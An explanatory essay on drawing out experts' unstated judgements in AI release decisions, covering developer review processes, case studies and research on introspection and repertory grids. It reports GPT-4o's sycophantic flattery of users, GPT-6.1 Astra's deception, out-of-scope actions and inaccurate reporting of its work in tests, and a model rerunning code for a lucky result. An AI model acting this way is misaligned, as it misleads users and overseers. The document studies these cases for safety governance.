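# Drawing out experts' unstated judgements in AI deployment and release decisions

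## Where expert judgement enters a release decision

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to offer a model to people outside the company, to restrict who may use it and for what, or to withhold it. Developers test a model heavily before they choose, and the largest publish policies on how the results should affect the decision. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence shows that the model has a dangerous ability, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether a model with excellent scores has a problem that no test covers. The people who make these judgements have often worked with many earlier models, and they cannot always explain what they are reacting to.

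Elicitation procedures put a person's judgement, and the reasons for it, into a form others can examine. Psychologists and engineers have used them for decades with experts in other fields. Little published work applies them to release decisions, so most of what outsiders know about judgement in these decisions comes from developers' own policies and from what developers say after a launch goes wrong.

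### What a developer can decide

A developer's staff can use a model every day before its release, and even if the developer decides not to release it. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff, and external deployment means release. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the post, staff can connect an internally deployed model to the internet, the messaging system Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk.

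Developers have several options between fully releasing a model and withholding it, and OpenAI used most of them for GPT-6 Astra in the late summer of 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company was slowing the release because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and that wider defensive use would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Two days later it released the model itself to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, includes further options, such as identity checks,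 caps on use, and conditions on who may fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) or download its weights (the numbers that make it up). A developer can also withdraw a model that it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published.

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed above its highest capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, in cybersecurity, Critical means that a model with the right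 tools and access can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within days of announcing that it had reached this level. Crossing the threshold meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but people still had to judge whether those safeguards were strong enough, and for which customers.

### The review steps

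OpenAI described four kinds of check for ChatGPT updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find it. In expert testing, the next step, experienced model designers spent a good deal of time talking to the model. Safety evaluations could block a launch. In 2025 these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, OpenAI added tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. It also measured hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception,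 but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their patterns of use.

OpenAI's staff call the expert testing "vibe checks", a term people at other organisations also use for any informal hands-on testing in which experienced people judge how a model feels to use. OpenAI's testers work from the Model Spec, a written standard for how the company wants its models to behave. But they have "internalized" it, in OpenAI's word, and add their own judgement and taste. A tester who has internalized a standard judges the model as a whole rather than clause by clause, and may find it hard to say afterwards which clause the model violated, if any. An A/B test, by contrast, produces figures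 that anyone in the meeting can read. OpenAI described no rule for what should happen if the two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

For big launches the company also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and the reasons for its release terms. System cards are the main public record of release decisions, and the developer chooses what goes in them. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments but reserves the right to redact or summarise some of the material. Developers may be disclosing less in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be due to revised indicators and newly scored companies, but most developers scored in both years also dropped,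 OpenAI by 14 points.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board oversees leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review decisions, and OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for these arrangements. They may change, since OpenAI was preparing a new version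 of the *Preparedness Framework* in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

This procedure requires judgement well before it reaches the chief executive. Test scores that reach "indicative" levels suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI writes in both policies that the finding also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The next steps also require judgement, because the advisory group has to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and leadership has to accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, so a written record should exist for severe risks. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only those risks, however, and not problems such as a model's unpleasant manner.

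Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its arrangements for release decisions more than once. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Axios reported that a rewrite in February 2026 rolled back the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its management, has been able to request external review of its Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Risk Reports and their external review are also prominent in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that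 took effect on 8 July. An outside reviewer can test the case written in such a report but will not learn of unease that nobody wrote down.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All twelve policies included some form of internal or external oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. The developers differ in how much they leave to judgement: Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

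### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for about a year. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

The fault came from training, in which developers refine a model by rewarding some answers over others. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

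Before OpenAI launched the model, the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The expert testers did not name it either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI knew at the time that it had to choose between favourable results and a few testers' impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

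Staff watched early usage for two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the launch had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on something its other measures had missed.

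The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to see whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for anyone, whereas the testers were judging it by something else.

The testers' misgivings alone do not show that OpenAI should have deferred to them. OpenAI wrote the account itself, knowing how the release had turned out. It does not report how many testers had misgivings, how strong these were, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. A remark that a new version seems slightly off is a serious warning if such remarks are rare. If the tester says this about every version, the remark carries almost no information, and the launch was a defensible bet. The people who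 made the decision needed to know which was the case, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody had kept count.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testing more weight, and consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when the A/B results looked good. A tester's impression could then, in principle, stop a release, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to share it or in what form they should report it.

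### The model OpenAI withheld in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that in internal tests the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reported that the model also wrote better, handled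 complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

In May 2025 OpenAI was using its measures of deception mainly to track progress. Sixteen months later deceptive behaviour helped to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with what the company promised after GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had good measurements and only the testers were uneasy, whereas press reports about Astra point to bad test results. The Astra case therefore does not show that OpenAI would block a launch on impressions alone.

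Jain named the areas in which the model fell short but did not explain what the bar was. It may have been a score that the model narrowly missed. It may have been a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI had reported earlier that month that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a successor that slipped back might fail for that reason alone. Or the bar may have been an overall verdict by people who weighed the model's persistence against its lapses. The talk of a trade-off fits this last reading best, because it implies that enough of one quality could make up for a lack of the other, but it doesn't rule out the other two. Jain also did not say publicly who made the final decision, or why OpenAI withheld the model instead of restricting its release, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before. Outsiders cannot tell whether Jain could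 have explained all this but chose not to or was not free to, or whether nobody at OpenAI could have put it fully into words.

### Informal checks beyond the large developers

Vibe checks are common outside the companies that train the largest models. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed nineteen people who build products on top of language models. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees' employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and their products included a system for writing up clinical conversations, voice interfaces for cars and tools for police work. Most of them used other companies' models, so they were judging a whole product, including its prompts, document search and interface, rather than the model alone.

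Twelve of the nineteen began with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable. Only three could clearly explain what they did. One had noticed over time what made an output seem good or bad, and had turned a list of these markers into criteria. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for a range of characters, judged whether each result sounded like a real person speaking, and entered marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The marks made her judgements easier to compare, but she still described the whole exercise as based on vibes.

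Seventeen of the nineteen participants had evaluation results but could not tell what to do with them, which is the problem named in the study's title. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted the point but could not tell from her remark whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers. Numerical scores could be just as unhelpful. Another participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness (how far its answers rest on the documents it has retrieved), and whether they would pull the product over bad scores, but nobody answered. So giving the GPT-4o testers a rating scale would not have been enough unless someone had also decided beforehand what to do about a low rating.

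Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and deserve support, whereas earlier researchers had treated the reliance on manual testing as a weakness to overcome. Their evidence partly supports this, since the experienced people in their small sample, recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, relied on such checks and valued them. But the researchers did not test whether the checks catch real faults. The figure of three in twelve also does not show that the other nine had nothing more to tell. The interviews covered methods, tools, constraints and office politics, and an interviewer who spent the whole hour on a single judgement might have learned much more.

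No one interviewed OpenAI's testers in April 2025 to draw out their unstated judgements. The people who decided on the GPT-4o update had an A/B result and a report that something felt slightly off. How could OpenAI have turned its testers' unease into something a decision-maker could weigh?

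## What makes a judgement tacit

A tester who reports that a model feels off may be unable to explain the feeling, may have a clear reason that nobody asked for, or may have no settled reason. An interviewer speaking to OpenAI's testers in April 2025 would have needed to find out which of these applied. Philosophers and sociologists have written about the inability to explain a judgement since the 1940s, and they disagree about how much an interview can recover.

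### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He rejected the idea that a person who acts intelligently first consults a rule and then applies it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so they would need a second rule for consulting the first, then a third, and would never get started. People must therefore be able to use some skills without consulting a rule first. One of Ryle's examples is the wit, who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give a recipe for doing so. Other people can tell from the jokes that the wit has this skill.

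Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but cannot say how. Polanyi adds that a witness can convey a good deal about a face by choosing from a police collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features. The witness still cannot say how they match a pictured nose to a remembered one. Several elicitation procedures similarly give experts cases to compare or judge instead of asking them to explain their judgement unprompted.

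In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken. Relational knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not, because it is secret, because nobody thought it worth mentioning, or because the expert does not realise what the listener lacks. Somatic knowledge lies in the body. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but the equations do not help a child to ride one. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among its members. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider has to understand what other road users expect, which varies from city to city and changes over time. Collins thinks nobody knows how to make collective knowledge explicit.

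All three kinds could contribute to a release decision. A tester may have noticed something and not thought it worth reporting (relational). Years of reading model outputs may have given a tester a quick sense of when one is odd, which is closest to the somatic kind. A company's staff share a changing sense of how much warmth towards a user is too much (collective). An interview with one tester can record how that tester sees the company's standard at the time, but the standard will keep changing.

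A tacit judgement is one that a person makes with some consistency but cannot readily explain. The consistency criterion comes from Ryle, who held that a skill shows in performance. The word "readily" allows for Collins's point that people can put some unspoken knowledge into words once they are asked the right question.

### Other reasons for having no explanation

Collins counts secrets as tacit. Treating them separately, as undisclosed judgements, is more useful in release decisions because an interviewer needs permission to learn a secret, whereas tacit judgements take a method to draw out. A judgement is undisclosed if the person could explain it now to a colleague with the right clearance.

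Some judgements stay unexplained only because nobody has asked. A plain, unhurried question to someone who has nothing to lose by answering is enough to identify these, and it takes so little effort that it should come before any elaborate procedure. Other judgements are vague. The person has an impression but draws no stable line, and will call the same output odd on Monday and fine on Thursday, so no interview can bring out the grounds for the distinction.

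The hardest explanations to deal with are those that experts make up, in good faith, when asked. These answers are fluent but have little to do with what led to the verdict. Because they seem complete, they are harder to notice than a vague or secretive expert's answers, where it is at least clear that something is missing.

### Three people who do not explain

The GPT-4o testers may have been using tacit judgement, but in its account OpenAI does not report whether anyone asked them to elaborate, or whether they could have identified the new version without being told which it was. Someone could easily have asked each tester for examples, then given them a mix of unlabelled replies from the old and new versions, with a few repeated, to see whether they could tell the versions apart and sorted the repeats the same way each time.

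Suppose a biologist outside the company, who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, reviews a model and concludes that its safeguards are too weak. The judgement is undisclosed because the biologist's four pages of reasons stay with the developer and the public will never see them. Part of the judgement may also be tacit. For instance, the biologist may have a sense that a particular answer would get a novice past a step where novices usually fail, and lifting the agreement would not put that sense into words.

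The third person is real and is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to partner organisations, who could use it only for cybersecurity. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, also considers whether it had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic defines this as the ability to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it "does not seem close" to being able to replace those staff, especially the senior ones. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by the officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It calls the decision informed but adds that it is "inherently difficult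 to make its basis legible".

Anthropic attributes the remark to the limits of its tests, although it sounds like an admission that the judgement is tacit. The model performs very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal evaluation, so scores cannot show where it falls short. This leaves open whether the officer could explain the judgement at length to a colleague. Anthropic also published some of the grounds for the judgement, describing three failures "in an attempt to capture the intuition". In the first, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking twice for a fact-check. In the second, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that a single test would have settled. In the third, it reran the same code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement.

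Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports, with Claude's help, for cases that were representative and easy to share. They illustrate the judgement, but the account doesn't show that they led the officer to it. Anthropic also attributes the model's unusually large gains to human research, but withholds the details as "research-sensitive", though it gave outside reviewers more. The published case therefore contains stated grounds, undisclosed grounds and an overall weighing that may be tacit. No public evidence shows whether the officer would weigh the same facts the same way again. Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at cyberattacks, not because of the officer's finding.

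### The argument behind elicitation

Repertory grids, interviews and the other procedures rest on an argument that their users seldom write out:

1. The expert tells cases apart consistently.
2. The expert cannot say how.
3. A procedure can bring out the grounds.
4. What the procedure brings out is what guided the judgement.

If all four hold, other people can examine the expert's grounds and give them their proper weight in a decision, but any of the four can fail.

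A developer can check whether a tester's judgements are consistent, but few seem to have done so. Consistency alone does not establish expertise, since a tester who objects to every update because it is new is also consistent. The unlabelled replies would reveal that habit.

It is harder than it looks to establish whether an expert really cannot say how they made a judgement, because an expert who cannot may still give a long explanation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noted that people are stumped when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, yet talk easily about why they like another person. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people had little or no direct access to the mental process in either case.

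Jankowicz (2001), in *Why does subjectivity make us nervous?*, calls the repertory grid a powerful and precise way of making tacit knowledge explicit, and applies it to the intuitive factors in bank lending and venture capital. Jankowicz also reports that financial institutions were willing to support such work but reluctant to adopt it. But if, as Ryle argues, a skill can work without a rule, there may be no sentence in the expert's head for an interviewer to find. The interviewer and the expert would then be writing a new description of the skill. That description can still be useful, as a grammar book is to non-native speakers, but the expert's agreement is a poor check on it, since native speakers agree with plenty of false rules about their own grammar.

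### Reasons that did not guide the choice

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments bear on the last premise, that what people report is what guided their judgement. In one, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and named the pair of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually all denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. In the other experiment, 378 people choosing between four different nightgowns also tended to favour those on the right.

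In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

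People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, and some of the copies lacked a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Readers were about equally moved with or without the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it believed that it had heightened the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same. This agreement supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people asked for their reasons draw on common theories about what usually causes what. These theories are often right, so people report correctly when the real cause is prominent and plausible.

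On this account, a tester who blames a model's chattiness may only be naming what anyone would name.

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own evidence. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people proved no better than the participants' reports. A student who attributed naming Tide to a mother's habits may have identified one real cause among several. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also asked only short questions, seconds or minutes after an ordinary choice, and the people they asked had no coaching in how to observe their own thinking. They leave open what a trained interviewer could learn from an expert who has judged hundreds of cases. Psychologists have separate rules for when to trust reports people give while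 still doing a task.

Staff interviewed after a launch may misremember what they thought before it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which students who had stated their views on school busing joined a discussion where a confederate of the experimenters argued persistently against them. Many changed their minds. When later asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered views much closer to their new ones, even though they knew the experimenters had the originals on file. None reported that the discussion had changed their position. A tester whose colleagues persuade them to drop an objection in a launch meeting might later sincerely remember never having had one, so a developer that wants to learn from the objection should get it in writing before the meeting.

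### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could not show that any one shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons, but three times the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

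Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent). Including swaps they mentioned only later, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces were very different. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. An interviewer therefore cannot tell from the confidence or detail of an answer whether it is true.

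Later researchers have questioned whether people fail to notice the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a team in Tübingen and Zurich replaced the card trick with pictures on a screen and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Across two experiments with 64 people, pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person mentioned them, and the team concluded that people often notice and keep quiet. Some comparisons rest on very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 had usable data for swaps they never reported. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in three experiments that participants were more likely to speak up when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

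These findings cast less doubt on introspection than on interviews. People who notice the swap and say nothing still know what they chose, but they give reasons for the other face because the person in charge seems to expect it. A tester whose manager asks "you were happy with this one, weren't you?" is in much the same position.

### Whether a better interview helps

Nisbett and Wilson had not tried coaching people. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) did, using the card trick, in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* They took their photographs from *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), which repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. In the 2013 study, 30 students each made 15 choices, three of them followed by a swap. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked why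 the student had chosen the face, as before. After the other, the experimenter laid the card face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer first asked the student to recall the moment of choice, including what they saw, what they heard and what they looked at first. The questions then went through the choice in increasingly fine steps. The interviewer asked how and never why, because "why" invites people to justify themselves, and never suggested an answer. Whenever the student drifted into general remarks, the interviewer returned to that one choice. The student turned over the card at the end.

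| | Swaps | Noticed at once | Noticed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "why" question | 48 | 5 (10%) | 16 (33%) |
| Guided interview | 25 | 8 (32%) | 20 (80%) |

Guided students also spoke far more, about 2,900 words on average against 208. The paper gives 24 guided trials in one place and 25 in another, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter. More important, most of the guided detections came at the end of the session, when the experimenter asked whether anything had seemed odd or explained the trick. The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using one who did not, but kept to the original procedure, and they argue that the recordings show the interviewer gave no hints.

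Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the interviews gave reliable access to how the students had chosen, but the experiment does not establish that. Detecting a swap requires remembering which face one picked, and the guided students had repeatedly called the two faces to mind. The researchers themselves credit this recall with the better detection, and the number of questions with the richer descriptions. Nobody checked whether the descriptions were accurate, and a student could remember the right face and still be wrong that the smile had decided the choice. The experiment is a good reason for someone interviewing testers to return to one specific output and avoid asking "why", but it does not show that the resulting explanation is true.

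*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have tested the wrong thing, because they ask people about the causes of a decision when introspection concerns the process of deciding. This may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it helps elicitation less, since the people deciding on a launch want to know which features of the model, if different, would change the tester's verdict, and that is a question about causes.

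Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, checked such causes directly. In their main experiments, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with the actual weights, worked out from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly without them. Across five studies with 1,144 people, participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers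 who had seen every choice and were paid for accuracy. Common theories about what people want in a home cannot fully explain that advantage.

Morris and colleagues gave people a short list of sensible attributes, while Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that people would be unlikely to think of, such as an item's position on a table. Both results fit the view that people report well on causes they were paying attention to and badly on the rest. A tester who senses that something is off about a model has no list of attributes, and the cause may be something nobody has named yet, so the more optimistic result, from Morris and colleagues, applies only in part.

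### The prediction test

An expert's explanation can be confident and detailed without being true, so it has to be checked against the expert's behaviour. A stated rule counts as the expert's own if it predicts that expert's verdicts on new cases. This test fits Ryle's view of skill because it does not require the rule to have been in the expert's head beforehand.

Suppose an interview with a tester yields the rule "a reply is off if it approves of the user's plan before examining it". A colleague applies the rule to 40 replies not used in the interview, and the tester judges the same 40 separately. The tester judges 10 of them to be off. The colleague flags 11, including 8 of the tester's 10, so the two agree on 35 of the 40.

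That figure means little without comparisons. Calling every reply fine would have matched the tester 30 times. When the tester judges the same replies again a week later, 37 verdicts match the first set, so no rule could be expected to do much better. A third comparison, which follows from Nisbett and Wilson's work, is with a list of what people generally dislike in chatbots, written by someone who has never met the tester. If that list matches the tester 31 times, the interview has brought out something particular to this tester. If it matches 35 times, as the rule did, the rule may well be the tester's, but the interview was unnecessary.

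Testers who have just stated a rule may try to live up to it, which would make the rule look better than it is. The developer can avoid this by collecting all the verdicts before the interview and withholding half of them from the interviewer. A rule can also pass by accident. If the replies that flatter users are usually long, "too long" will predict the verdicts nearly as well as "too flattering", and anyone who acts on it will shorten the replies and leave the flattery in. The new cases should therefore include short flattering replies and long plain ones. An analyst can also skip the interview, fit weights to an expert's past verdicts, and test them the same way. Either way, passing the test shows what the expert responds to, but the expert may still be wrong about the model.

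The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement is harder to test this way, because a new model arrives only every few months and the officer gives one verdict on each. The officer could instead judge smaller cases, such as a hundred research tasks the model had attempted, and decide whether a senior researcher would have handed in each piece of work. Anthropic could then write down the officer's reasons as a rule and show outside reviewers both the rule and how well it matched the officer's judgements on tasks the rule's author had not seen.

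## The repertory grid: finding the distinctions an expert uses

Many experts have no rule ready to test against their verdicts, so a repertory grid interview starts from comparisons. The interviewer shows the expert real cases, three at a time, and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. The expert then rates every case on each distinction that comes up. The ratings form a table of numbers, the grid, in which the two of them can look for patterns that neither noticed during the conversation.

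### Kelly's theory of constructs

The American psychologist George Kelly devised the method for use in therapy and published it in 1955 as part of his theory of personal construct psychology. Kelly thought that people behave somewhat like scientists, forming expectations, acting on them, and revising them when events turn out differently. In his theory, people build these expectations from constructs. A construct is a distinction with two ends, such as "friendly" against "cold", that a person uses to group some people or events together and set others apart.

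*Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) picks out the parts of Kelly's theory that matter for interviewing experts. Kelly held that every construct has two ends, so understanding what a person means by "friendly" requires knowing what they contrast it with, which may be "cold" for one person and "professional" for another. Each construct also applies to a limited range of things. People treat some constructs as kinds of others, so someone who regards politeness as a form of considerateness will expect polite people to be considerate.

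As a therapist, Kelly wanted to get past patients' defences to the distinctions that governed their behaviour. Shaw and Gaines (1987) describe the same problem in getting knowledge from experts in *KITTEN*, their paper on interviewing software of the same name. An interviewer can use the method without accepting all of Kelly's theory, because the expert only has to tell cases apart and find some words for the difference once the cases are side by side.

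### Choosing the cases

Kelly called the cases elements, which in a study of release decisions are past or possible releases. Shaw and Gaines advise starting with about six to twelve, all of the same type and level of complexity, that together cover the topic as fully as possible. The expert has to know each one well. An interviewer should therefore not mix the launch of a major model with a small change to a system prompt, or include a launch from before the expert joined the company. The expert can refer to the releases by letter to keep their names private.

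Kelly gave patients roles such as "best friend" or "rejected teacher" and asked them to name a real person for each. An interviewer could similarly ask a tester to name a release that went better than expected, one the tester argued against, and one the tester would take back. Because the tester chooses the cases, the interviewer has less opportunity to pick ones that suit a theory.

The choice of elements limits which distinctions can come up. Baum (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique*, asked 30 students to compare diagrams made of points and lines to find out which visual features people notice. All the diagrams were black, so Baum could not expect anyone to mention colour. A release grid would have the same problem if it included only models that the developer hosts. The developer could withdraw every one of them, so an expert who cares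 a great deal about withdrawal might never bring it up. The grid needs a model with published weights, and releases that the developer restricted or withheld. Baum suggests asking participants for further cases unlike the ones they have seen, or adding imaginary extremes such as the best and worst possible.

If a model was withheld, nobody knows whether its problems would have shown up early or late, so the expert has to guess or leave the rating blank.

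One repertory grid study of ordinary computing projects comes fairly close to release decisions. For *Towards an Understanding of Why and How ICT Projects Are Initiated*, Wut Yi and MacDonell (2014) interviewed 18 managers and other IT staff at six organisations about 49 projects. Most projects had begun in the hope of greater efficiency or lower costs, and pressure from competitors was rarely a reason. But the researchers asked why projects had started, so their results are little help in understanding how managers told a good proposal from one they turned down. To save participants' time, they held ordinary interviews, and Wut Yi later picked the constructs out of the transcripts. The participants therefore didn't make comparisons in threes, the step at which people are most likely to find words for something they have not said before.

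### Comparing three at a time

The interviewer shows the expert three elements, called a triad, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Three is the smallest number that can produce both a similarity and a difference. Suppose an expert looks at releases A, E and F and answers that the company could have pulled A and E back the same day. The interviewer still needs the other end of the construct, and can get it by asking how F differed or by asking for the opposite of the description. These questions may get different answers. F may have differed because people had already downloaded the weights, whereas the opposite of "the same day" may be "after weeks of negotiation with customers". The interviewer should write down both answers and ask which one the expert had in mind.

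Bradshaw and colleagues found that experts can easily list the things they look for, but that the terms are less interesting than those from a grid, because a list can include anything true of the cases, while a triad requires something that tells them apart. They cite a physician who diagnosed problems with the movement of the heart wall and did not mention the key sign, a blue finger, until he had completed a grid. An interviewer of testers would hope for a similar result, but the example involves only one physician, in a report by people who build grid software, and he might have mentioned the finger in a longer ordinary interview.

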